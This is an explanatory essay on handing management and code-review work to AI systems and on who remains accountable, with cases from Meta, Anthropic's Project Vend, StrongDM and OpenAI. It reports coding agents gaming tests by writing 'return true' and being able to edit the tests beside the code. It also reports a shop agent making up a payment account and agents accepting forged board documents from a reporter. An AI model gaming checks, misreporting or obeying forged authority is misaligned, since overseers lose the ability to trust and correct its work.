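# AI in management and review roles: who is accountable when no human understands what was built

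## What managers and reviewers do, and what it means to be accountable

In most organisations, managers assign work, reviewers check and approve it, and someone answers for it if it turns out badly. Companies have begun to give the managing and reviewing to AI systems, and some software now reaches its users without anyone having read its code. That software may work well, but when it fails, it is not obvious who could explain the failure or who should bear the consequences.

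Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice on gift cards. Customers complain, and a product manager decides that fixing this matters more than the other work on the list. A team lead gives the job to an engineer, who finds the faulty calculation, rewrites a dozen lines and submits them as a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues check before anyone merges it into the software.

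From here the steps vary between companies, but Google has described its own in detail. The author uploads the change with a description, and a review tool displays the new lines against the old. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises and uploads again as many times as needed. The change then needs three approvals. Another engineer must confirm that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it, and marks it "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language must confirm that the code follows the language's conventions. Often one colleague gives all three approvals, and a senior author who owns the code and holds the qualification needs only the "looks good to me". An intern can propose the same change but needs an owner to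 approve it. With rare exceptions, at least one colleague looks at every change before it goes into Google's codebase.

The shop then releases the new version. If it gets the tax wrong in some other way, the engineer on call has to find out why, possibly at night. The team lead explains the failure to a director. The company refunds its customers and may have to explain the error to the tax authority.

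### The work of managing and reviewing

Textbooks used to sum up management as planning, organising, coordinating and controlling. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar who observed five chief executives in the 1960s, argued in *The Manager's Job* that this list barely describes what managers do. He proposed ten roles, which Thinkers50's *The Nature of Managerial Work* briefly defines. They include monitoring flows of information, passing information to subordinates, handling whatever is not routine, and deciding "who gets what and who will do what". Much of this work is conversation. OpenStax's *What are the roles that managers play in organizations?* cites a study by Rosemary Stewart in which 160 British managers spent 47% of their time with peers and 41% with people in their own unit.

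Reviewing involves more than catching mistakes. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft developers at work, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, most of them small logic errors, and only five comments dealt with security. Twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as clearer or tidier code, as concerned defects. In the next largest group of comments, reviewers tried to understand the change and authors explained it.

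A count of comments is a rough measure, since one comment about a security hole may matter as much as a hundred about variable names. The sample also came from a single company, and the count misses what reviewers learn but don't write down, which the people in the study valued a good deal. Managers told Bacchelli and Bird that they used review to prepare "backup developers" for code that only one or two experts knew, and to make sure that nobody could alter the product in secret. Google likewise ranks checking that other people can follow the code above checking that it is correct, because engineers will read it many more times than they write it. According to *Modern Code Review*, a study of Google that drew on logs of 9 million reviewed changes, lightweight review has become the norm in much open-source and industrial software.

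Between them, managers and reviewers assign work, pass on information, monitor progress, find errors, spread knowledge of the system, approve work, stop work that should not continue, and answer for the outcome. Any job that involves checking, approving, correcting or stopping the work of others is an oversight role, whatever its title.

An AI system can do a fair number of these tasks. An AI agent, a system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, can sort the complaints about gift cards, pick an engineer (or another agent) for the job, comment on the pull request, run the tests and block the merge if they fail. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, describes teams that let a bot review code first but still require a human to sign off. Some developers who work alone rely on AI even more, and he quotes one,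 Peter Steinberger, who no longer reads most of his code.

Approval can be only partly handed to an AI system. In Google's system, "looks good to me" is a permission setting that a program could switch on as easily as a person could. But a colleague who switches it on also vouches for the change, and everybody knows whom to ask about it later. If an AI system switches it on instead, the change has permission but no person has vouched for it. Answering for the outcome is even harder to hand over, because it takes someone whom others can call to account.

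### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a boss, a court, an auditor or a journalist. This definition is narrower than ordinary speech, where "accountable" is often little more than a compliment. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition fits companies equally well.

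The same person can both receive an explanation and owe one. When the gift-card repair goes wrong, the engineer explains it to the team lead, who then has to explain it to the director. At each step, one person provides information, and the other asks questions and then makes a judgement. Being able to explain what one did and why is the part of accountability called answerability.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks consequences must be possible but need not occur, so an official who explains herself well and goes unpunished was still accountable. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without having the power to punish, and because a forum may approve of what it hears.

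This rules out some things that are mistaken for accountability. A company that publishes all its code and a log of every decision is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular body examines the material and can demand an explanation. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and barriers that work in advance. An automatic test that blocks a faulty change controls what the engineer can release, and it works without anyone having to justify anything.

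Accountability concerns past conduct, but people who expect questions also behave differently beforehand. Google reports that programmers take more care with their code because someone is about to review it. This effect is one reason to doubt that an AI system could be the actor in Bovens's sense. A language model can produce an explanation on request and respond to follow-up questions. Its developer can retrain it, and a customer can stop using it, but the consequences fall on companies and people, and they are the ones with a reason to be careful in advance.

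Identifying the actor is hard even when only humans are involved. At least four people worked on those dozen lines of tax code, and a policy in a large public body may involve many more. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this "problem of many hands". It can treat the organisation as a single actor, which avoids having to work out who did what. It can start at the top and blame the chief, as parliaments do with ministers. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which he thinks suits only small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, as medical tribunals do with doctors. He considers this last approach the most morally defensible, but it also requires the most detailed knowledge of what happened.

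Moral responsibility differs from accountability. Someone is morally responsible for a harm if she deserves blame for it, which usually requires that she had some control over what happened and could have known better. A minister who has to resign over a clerk's error that he could not have prevented is accountable for it without being much to blame. Somebody who behaves badly may also be to blame without ever being asked to account for it. The two ideas share a root, and *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (Bovens, 2007) points out that the Dutch words for both derive from the verb "to answer". Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine has done harm and no person seems to deserve the blame.

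Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Sometimes it depends on fault, but under strict liability the injured party need not prove that the defendant was careless. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the airline had argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A company can owe money in such a case even if nobody there can explain why the chatbot answered as it did.

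### Four degrees of delegation

To delegate is to give a task, and the authority to decide it, to another person or to a system. How much authority goes across can vary a great deal. With the approval of software changes as the example, four degrees are worth telling apart:

1. The AI advises. It comments on the pull request, and a person decides whether to approve.
2. The AI decides unless a person objects. The change goes in after an hour, say, if nobody has stopped it, so silence counts as consent.
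3. The AI decides and a person audits samples. Somebody reads perhaps one change in fifty, probably after release.
4. The AI decides alone. People may watch a dashboard, but no human judgement comes between the change and the customers.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a similar scale in 1978, with ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the familiar levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent involves an approver only when it needs approval in risky situations specified beforehand, and an observer can only monitor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves,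 adopts these five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, has four levels, from pure assistance to "human-out-of-the-loop".

Feng and colleagues stress that designers choose how much autonomy an agent has. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if it runs unattended on a simple task. Better models therefore do not by themselves move a company from taking an AI's advice to letting it decide alone; somebody has to choose to do that. Their definition also allows the "user" to be another AI system. An agent could work at the approver level with a second agent granting the approvals, and the company could truthfully report that every risky change had an approver.

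Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to all such scales. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single line from human control to full automation wrongly implies that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and also gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. His point also holds for software, where a team that lets an AI system approve changes may still firmly control what the product is for and how to withdraw a bad release. But a team can have that control without knowing what is in a particular change. Whether a person looked at the change therefore still matters, and the four degrees at least record that. A single team may also be at several degrees at once if an AI system assigns the work alone but people keep the final approval.

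### The IBM line and three questions

People who distrust such delegation like to quote a page said to come from an internal IBM training course in 1979. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that "a computer must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post from February 2017, whose author later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched several times and found nothing, but this doesn't prove much because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. The page may well be genuine, but its date and source rest on one person's word. Osmani quotes a version that ends by assigning the job to "the human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear on the photographed page.

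The argument behind the 1979 principle has a gap, because in organisations the person who answers for a decision need not be the one who made it. Ministers answer for decisions that civil servants made, and a person could likewise answer for a computer's decision. California's legislature has moved in roughly this direction. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts describes this as the 1979 principle inverted, but adds that the law does not create strict liability and that companies can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

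A minister, though, can ask the civil servant what happened. If one AI system wrote the change to the shop's tax software and another approved it, the team lead may have nobody to ask. Asking who is accountable for software that no human understands therefore means asking three questions. Can someone explain what the software did and why? Can someone correct it, which includes noticing the fault, stopping the harm and making a repair that doesn't break something else? Can the people it harmed get compensation from someone?

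Different people may be able to correct a fault, explain it and compensate customers for it. An engineer can often restore yesterday's version of the shop without knowing what was wrong with today's. An outside expert may be able to explain a fault exactly but have no authority to fix it. The shop or its insurer can refund every customer even if nobody knows why the tax was wrong.

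## How management work is handed to AI systems

Ride-hailing companies were the first to hand a manager's job to software on a large scale. When a passenger orders an Uber, a program, not a dispatcher, receives the positions of nearby cars and the passenger's destination, sets a price and offers the trip to a driver. Passengers then rate the driver, and drivers with a low average can lose access to the app. In a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft, Min Kyung Lee and three colleagues named this algorithmic management. Delivery platforms work similarly, and some restaurants and grocery shops use related software to put their fastest staff on the busiest shifts. A driver may never deal with a human manager, which is one reason some laws now require human review of certain decisions about workers.

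Programs of this kind use a few quantities that somebody chose in advance, such as distance, price and rating. AI agents built on language models can also read emails, meeting notes and code, and can write instructions in ordinary sentences, so they can do more of an office manager's work. Typically, a person gives a goal to a lead agent. The lead agent splits it into tasks, writes instructions for each and sends them to other agents or to people. When the results come back, it compares them with the instructions and either accepts them or asks for another attempt. It stops when it judges that the work meets the goal, or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

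At the online shop with the gift-card problem, an agent with all of these powers would divide the work with people roughly as follows.

| Function | What the AI receives | What it decides | What reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Complaints, open tasks, who is free | Which fault comes first and who repairs it | A task, or nothing if another agent does the repair |
| Passing on information | Messages, meeting transcripts, sales figures | What belongs in the summary | The summary |
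| Monitoring progress | Logs, test results, deadlines | Whether the work is late or going wrong | An alert, past some threshold |
| Checking results | The finished change and the instructions for it | Whether to accept it or send it back | Disputed cases, or a sample |
| Approving and stopping | The result of the check, and a policy on risk | Whether to release, hold or escalate | Whatever the policy marks as risky |

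In every row, the AI selects what the person sees. Human subordinates also select what they report, but a director who wonders about a summary can ask the team lead what he left out, and he may remember a complaint that struck him as odd. When an agent wrote the summary, she can search the records or ask the agent to look again, provided that something makes her question the summary.

Companies often start by giving AI a narrower job, such as scheduling. At Valvoline, an American chain of oil-change garages, AI cut the time managers spent on weekly staff schedules from over two hours to about 15 minutes, according to Workday, which sells personnel software and so has an interest in the result. Scheduling is a good task to hand over because managers find out within days if a schedule leaves a garage short of staff, whereas a poor decision about which product risks matter can take years to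 show.

### The argument for AI managers

Two prominent advocates want companies to go much further. Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and Paul Cheek is a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Their shared argument comes to this:

1. Much of middle management consists of moving information around a company and reconciling it.
2. AI systems can do that work faster and far more cheaply than people.
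3. One senior person can therefore oversee far more work, with fewer managers in between.

In *AI agents need middle managers too* (2026), an October commentary for the *Financial Times*, Lee argues that once the cost of moving and reconciling corporate information collapses, the roles built for that work must change, though, as its headline suggests, they need not be abolished. He had given more detail that August in the *People's Daily*. *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026), roughly "how to win in the AI era", proposes building companies around "directly responsible individuals", who each have full responsibility for a business result, work across departments and direct many AI workers. In a start-up, 70% to 80% of the core staff might hold this role, with no surplus middle layer. Lee thinks large traditional companies should move more slowly and begin by promoting their best middle managers into it. The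 chief executive would use a "manager AI" that works through options and makes recommendations, while a human makes the final decision.

Lee also has a commercial interest in the subject. In July 2026 he launched an AI product to help top executives make decisions, the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reported in *AI迈入决策时代*. At the launch he argued that AI agents can point out flaws in a plan that employees would not mention because of personal loyalty or deference to rank.

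In *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, Cheek argues that companies built hierarchies because one person could not manage a thousand, and created middle management to route information because they had no networks. Now, he says, data moves up the chain of command, people summarise and debate it at every level, and the market has moved by the time a decision comes back down. He compares the human in the loop to a driver who brakes later than an automatic system would. He would save people's time for cases where delegation could do real damage, but he considers human hesitation a bottleneck, not a safeguard, in decisions such as pricing adjustments, supply-chain routing and customer support.

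The first premise is partly right. Several of Mintzberg's managerial roles are about information, but others, such as deciding who gets what, are not. Reconciling information often requires a decision too. If the sales department counts a gift card as revenue when it is bought and finance counts it when it is spent, their totals will disagree, and whoever picks one figure for the board has made an accounting choice. An agent that merges the two reports makes the same choice, possibly without anyone noticing. IMD, a Swiss business school, has published a related objection that managers look easy to replace because people assume leaders make the choices and managers merely carry them out.

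Lee points out that the price of running AI models fell by about 99.4% in two years, but that figure doesn't include the cost of checking whether the answers are right. Cheek writes that a company deploying a new agent will at first spend longer auditing its output than doing the work would have taken, which he calls a "reliability tax". In his view, the winners push through this stage to "trust-based autonomy". But a company's costs fall when it stops checking, whether it stops because its checks have found almost nothing wrong for a year or because everyone is tired of checking. Lee's figures also suggest that savings on particular tasks don't reliably show up in a company's financial results. He cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten companies used AI but only 39% saw a substantial financial return, which he blames on companies collecting a dozen agents that can't share data.

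His remedy is to connect AI to a company's whole workflow. An article from the United Nations University (UNU) goes further, describing a company with an AI system at its centre that "holds the continuously updated factual state" of the business. But such a system can hold only what somebody or something recorded. The shop's ticket system shows that an engineer fixed the tax fault in two hours. It doesn't show that she was uneasy about the fix or that the one colleague who understands the tax tables is thinking of leaving, both of which a team lead might learn over lunch.

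Advocates of AI management can answer that human managers have blind spots too, and that subordinates polish what they report. Companies can also record more, for instance by transcribing every meeting, although people who know they are being recorded may save awkward remarks for private conversations. This is less of a problem when the workers are AI agents, because a company can log every message they exchange. But the log may record an agent's claim to have run a test without showing whether the test was any good.

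The conclusion depends on how much of a manager's time AI frees. Toby Roberts, an executive at the property website Zillow, told a conference covered by Fortune (2025) that managers could oversee larger teams if they were relieved of day-to-day minutiae. If a manager spends a share *f* of her time with each subordinate on moving information, and AI takes over all of that work, she can manage 1/(1 − *f*) times as many people. If *f* is one half, she can manage twice as many. To manage ten times as many, she would have to hand over nine tenths of the work she does for each of them. Liu, in *Could AI wipe out middle management?*, makes a similar point about economies, where progress depends on the weakest link in a process. He cites the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who has 100 million times more transistors than a researcher had in the 1970s but estimates that he is perhaps two or three times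 as productive.

The consultancy Deloitte agrees with Lee that "relay" layers will shrink as AI takes over routing, summarising and first-pass checking. But it expects the remaining managers to handle ambiguous cases, exceptions and the training of juniors, and to face harder judgement calls even if they oversee only five people.

Easier access to information therefore supports a moderately wider span of control. The very wide spans that Lee and Cheek describe also require companies to delegate decisions, which moves them from the first of the four degrees of delegation towards the third or fourth. A board or a court could still question Lee's directly responsible individual, but that person might know the sales figures and have little idea how the agents achieved them.

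### Meta's product risk reviews

At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, teams of employees used to assess each new feature for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content, and had to approve it before release. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

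Under the new process, the team building a feature fills in a questionnaire. In most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements and launches the feature. People still review some projects, for instance when the risks are new or the team wants a second opinion. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including youth risk, AI safety, violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

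Several insiders disliked the plan. A former executive said that launching faster with less scrutiny and opposition meant "you're creating higher risks". An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers were there to give a human view of how things can go wrong. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, saw room for some automation but said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought automation could cut duplicated effort, as long as people kept a check on it.

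Krieger's objection would stand even if the AI had excellent judgment. The AI bases its decision on a questionnaire filled in by people who want to launch the product. If they don't realize that strangers could use a new photo feature to find a teenager's school, their answers may not mention anything that would alert the AI to the risk. A human assessor could miss it too, but her job was to ask about risks the team hadn't considered. Meta's main safeguard is to audit the automated decisions, which places the system at about the third degree of delegation. Auditors who look only at the questionnaire and the decision will lack the same information as the AI, so a useful audit has to examine the product itself.

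The US privacy group EPIC has argued that AI cannot accurately assess risks that are partly social or make up for flawed policies. It notes that Meta changed its chatbot rules only after journalists reported that the bots were having sexual conversations with minors. An automated reviewer that correctly applied the old rules would presumably have approved those chatbots.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu, in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025), reported that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, had told staff that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number of jobs cut at more than 100 and says the affected teams seem to be those responsible for complying with a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission.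 Under that settlement, Meta paid $5 billion and accepted independent privacy audits every other year until 2039. The auditors are a forum in Bovens's sense, and Meta will have to justify the automated process to them.

Meta has since presented the change as a success. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, which it published in March 2026, says that experts often used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start, and puts the volume at tens of thousands of reviews a year. If 90% of these were automated, people would still handle a few thousand. Whether the new process is safer depends on how often it passes something that the old reviewers would have stopped, which neither the number of reviews nor the hours saved measures.

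### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

Anthropic has tried handing an entire small business to one of its Claude models. In Project Vend, which it ran with the testing company Andon Labs from the spring of 2025, the model, nicknamed Claudius, managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves at its request.

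Claudius lost money. It turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Around 1 April, it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets for Claudius and decided whether it could treat customers leniently when it asked to. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved roughly eight lenient requests for every one it refused, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes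 had long exchanges at night about eternal transcendence. The shop's finances improved and weeks with a loss became rare, but Anthropic gave Cash little of the credit. Making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it promised anything had helped more.

In one near miss, an employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions at a price fixed in advance. Both agents, Cash and Claudius, were keen until another person pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The layer of AI management added no protection in this case. The episode also casts doubt on Lee's hope that AI advisers will speak up where employees stay silent, since both agents were eager to please.

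A version of the shop in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did worse. Reporters talked Claudius into giving away nearly everything, including a PlayStation it had bought for "marketing". Andon Labs brought in Cash to restore order, but a reporter presented forged board documents suspending the chief executive's powers. Both agents eventually accepted the documents, whereas a human chief executive would probably have called a board member to check.

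These trials used models from 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the particular blunders are weak evidence of what an AI manager would do today. Customers also tried to trick the agents for fun, more than they would in most shops. The forged documents still illustrate a problem that better reasoning only partly solves. An agent that learns about its company entirely through messages needs an independent way to confirm who has authority over it.

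### Whether companies are cutting managers because of AI

Fortune reported in December 2025 that Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey were cutting management layers while deploying AI agents for routine work, but this does not show that one change caused the other. When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, ordered a higher ratio of staff to managers in September 2024, he complained of too many meetings and slow approvals, not of work that AI could now do.

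The most direct figure comes from a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, in which around 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year (cited in Goldman, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, 2026). This is evidence that such cuts are common, but the share of companies making them may differ from 41%, because many respondents may work for the same large employers. The figure also doesn't identify AI as the cause.

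Other widely quoted numbers are predictions. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) cites a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders in which 38% expected fewer middle managers as companies adopt AI, 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders, and only 4% expected cuts among top executives. IMD repeats an estimate by the research firm Gartner that many companies might lose half of their middle managers by the end of the year. Gartner originally predicted in 2024 that one in five organisations would use AI to remove more than half of their middle managers by 2026.

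The cuts to Meta's risk teams come closer to a documented case, because the company gave technology as the reason. But many of those jobs were in review, not management. Radical Compliance also points out that the quoted parts of Protti's memo mention automation but never AI, and that Meta, like many companies, had hired heavily in the early 2020s. It suspects that some executives use AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted anyway.

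None of these figures shows that AI is reducing the number of management layers. To show that, researchers would have to compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, counting the layers in each before and after. The Conference Board has more direct evidence on accountability. In the companies it surveyed, ownership of leadership decisions about AI was often inconsistent or unclear.

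## How software is built and approved without a human reader

Some software teams have automated more of their reviewing than Meta's risk organisation has. In 2026, teams at StrongDM, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they release code that, in many cases, no person has read. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the coding agents they use, and nearly all the published figures come from the teams themselves. The argument for working this way is that agents now write more code than people can read, and that human reading was never a very good check.

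### More code than people can read

Anthropic keeps much of its code in one large repository, a store that holds the code and the history of every change to it. Anthropic (2026) reports merging about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read each one:

- 30,000 changes × 10 minutes = 300,000 minutes, or 5,000 hours a day
- 5,000 hours ÷ 8 hours = 625 full-time reviewers

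In May, 52 reviewers would have been enough. But the September figure looks more like a peak than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. At 17,000 changes a day, the company would need about 354 reviewers.

Ten minutes may also be too short. Klaassen, in *i stopped reading code my code reviews got better*, estimates that a manager spends 20 to 40 minutes on 200 lines. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers caught far fewer defects if they read faster than about 500 lines an hour, or more than 200 to 400 lines at a sitting. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer can read about 80 lines in ten minutes, and hardly anyone could keep up that pace for eight hours. But many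 of the 30,000 changes are probably tiny.

Klaassen estimates that writing code used to take five to ten times as long as reviewing it, which made human review practical. If reviewing takes a tenth as long as writing and agents multiply a team's output by ten, reviewing that output takes as many hours as writing used to. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's output per engineer had tripled in a year by March 2026, and customers complained that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read carefully. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults, but the low starting point suggests that AI review often replaced a skim.

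The sum shows that people can't read everything at this volume, but not that a company has to merge this much code. If the demand for merging code is "practically infinite", as Anthropic says, any fixed number of readers will delay some merges. Each company then makes a business decision about how much delay to accept so that people can read the code, and a medical device company might decide differently from one that makes a coding tool.

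The sum also doesn't cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose code is in a separate repository. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) gives no daily total for that repository, but says that line-by-line human review has become incredibly difficult there too, if not impossible.

### Whether reading was the right check

Even a team with enough readers might have reason to use them differently. Wang and the two co-authors call "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for two better questions: what could go wrong with this change, and which check would catch it? In the case of the online shop's gift-card fault, a tired engineer could easily read past the line that adds tax a second time, but a test that buys a £20 gift card and checks the total would catch the fault every time. Willison (2026) similarly wrote in August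 that reading every line has "never been the most effective way to validate a change". Bacchelli and Bird counted review comments at Microsoft and found that few concerned defects, which fits this view.

But tests check only for problems that someone anticipated. A person who opens the gift-card repair to look at the tax may notice that it also writes customers' card numbers to a log file. This is a good objection to relying on tests alone, but a weaker one to using an AI reviewer, which can also read the whole change and comment on anything in it. The dispute is then about how often the AI reviewer notices such problems and whether it has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code.

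Wang accepts that review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. The proxy argument doesn't cover this purpose, because even a perfect automatic check would teach nobody anything. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, points out that an engineer who wanted to change another team's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions. He thinks much of the delay this caused was waste, but some of it was "the process by which your understanding became mine".

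### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM has gone furthest in building software without human readers. In July 2025 Justin McCarthy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, set up a team of three whose charter included the words "Hands off!". McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team came to forbid humans from writing or reviewing code. He traces the idea to late 2024, when a new version of Claude 3.5 could work on long coding tasks without its mistakes accumulating until the program broke down.

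The process starts with a specification of what the software should do and a set of scenarios for judging it. Agents write the code, run it, look at the results and revise, repeating these steps until the software behaves acceptably.

At first the team relied on ordinary tests, and the agents cheated. They often wrote "return true", which makes the code answer yes to everything. If a test checks that an employee with the right permission can open a file, code that always answers yes will pass, but it will also open the file for everyone else. Adding more tests didn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests stored beside it.

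The team responded by writing scenarios, which it often stored outside the codebase. A scenario is a short story about a user. For example, a new employee asks for access to the finance folder, her manager agrees, and she gets in. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data so that a model can't score well by memorising the answers. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the method to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

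A language model then judges what happened in each run. Since much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI and may behave differently from one run to the next, a plain pass or fail doesn't fit well. The team measures "satisfaction" instead:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

The score is easy to track, but an average can hide a serious fault. If the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and 980 of the 1,000 runs succeed, satisfaction is 98%. The 20 failures might be scattered at random, or they might all come from the one scenario in which a dismissed employee should lose her access, meaning that this feature never works. The score also depends on how the judging model assesses user satisfaction. McCarthy doesn't say what score StrongDM requires before a release, or how many faults turned up afterwards.

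To run so many scenarios, the team also had agents build replicas of the outside services that its product connects to, including Slack, Jira, Google Drive and the login service Okta. As Willison understood it, the team gave the agents a service's public documentation and had them write a small program that imitates the service. Jay Taylor, who created the replicas, said he aimed for full compatibility with the most popular libraries developers use to connect to the real service. Simulated employees posted in the imitation Slack day and night, asking for access to things. This setup lets StrongDM run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the real services' usage limits, and test failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

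A replica built like this is probably most accurate for behavior that the documentation describes correctly. If Slack does something undocumented when two requests arrive at once, the replica may not do it, and StrongDM's product could pass every scenario but fail for a customer. More scenarios wouldn't reveal the difference, so somebody has to compare the replica with the real service.

Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, was impressed by the replicas but startled by the choice of product. The software manages who has permission to use what, and he calls security software "the last thing you would expect" to be built from unreviewed AI code. He also balked at the price. McCarthy suggests that a factory spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room for improvement, which Willison calculates as $20,000 a month per engineer. Instead of paying people to read the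 code, StrongDM pays for a very large amount of automatic testing.

### OpenAI's million lines

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any of the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines, all written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three engineers, and later seven, directed some 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The product is an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers. Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

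A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 80 minutes to read one pull request, and four hours and 40 minutes to read 3.5 a day. The engineers could therefore have read everything, but it would have taken more than half of every working day. This estimate is rough because the total includes documentation and configuration files and excludes lines that agents wrote and later deleted.

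To make a change, an engineer describes a task and starts the agent. Codex writes the code, reviews it and asks other agents to review it too, then responds to their comments and revises until they all approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own. By early 2026, Codex could take a single instruction and reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video of the fixed version and merge the change. It turns to a person "only when judgment is required", which the agent itself has to determine.

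The engineers spent most of their effort on the agents' working environment. They gave Codex a separate running copy of the product for each change, with its own logs and performance data, so that it could click through the screens and check requirements such as starting up in under 800 milliseconds. Early progress was slower than the team had expected. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked.

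They also organised the code primarily for agents to read, and only secondarily for people. Codex can't access decisions that exist only in chat threads or people's heads, so the team wrote them into the repository. One huge instruction file crowded out the task itself and soon went out of date, so a file of about 100 lines now serves as a table of contents for the rest of the instructions. Automatic checks, which Codex also wrote, enforce a strict architecture in which each part of the program may depend only on certain others. Within those limits, agents can write code that people find ugly, as long as it is correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs".

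Google's reviewers instead judge code by whether a colleague can follow it. The two standards may often agree, because clear names and written reasons help any reader. A new engineer might find OpenAI's repository easier to learn than an older one whose history is scattered through emails. But where the standards conflict, OpenAI's team has chosen what is convenient for the agent, which may make it harder for a person to trace a fault without an agent's help.

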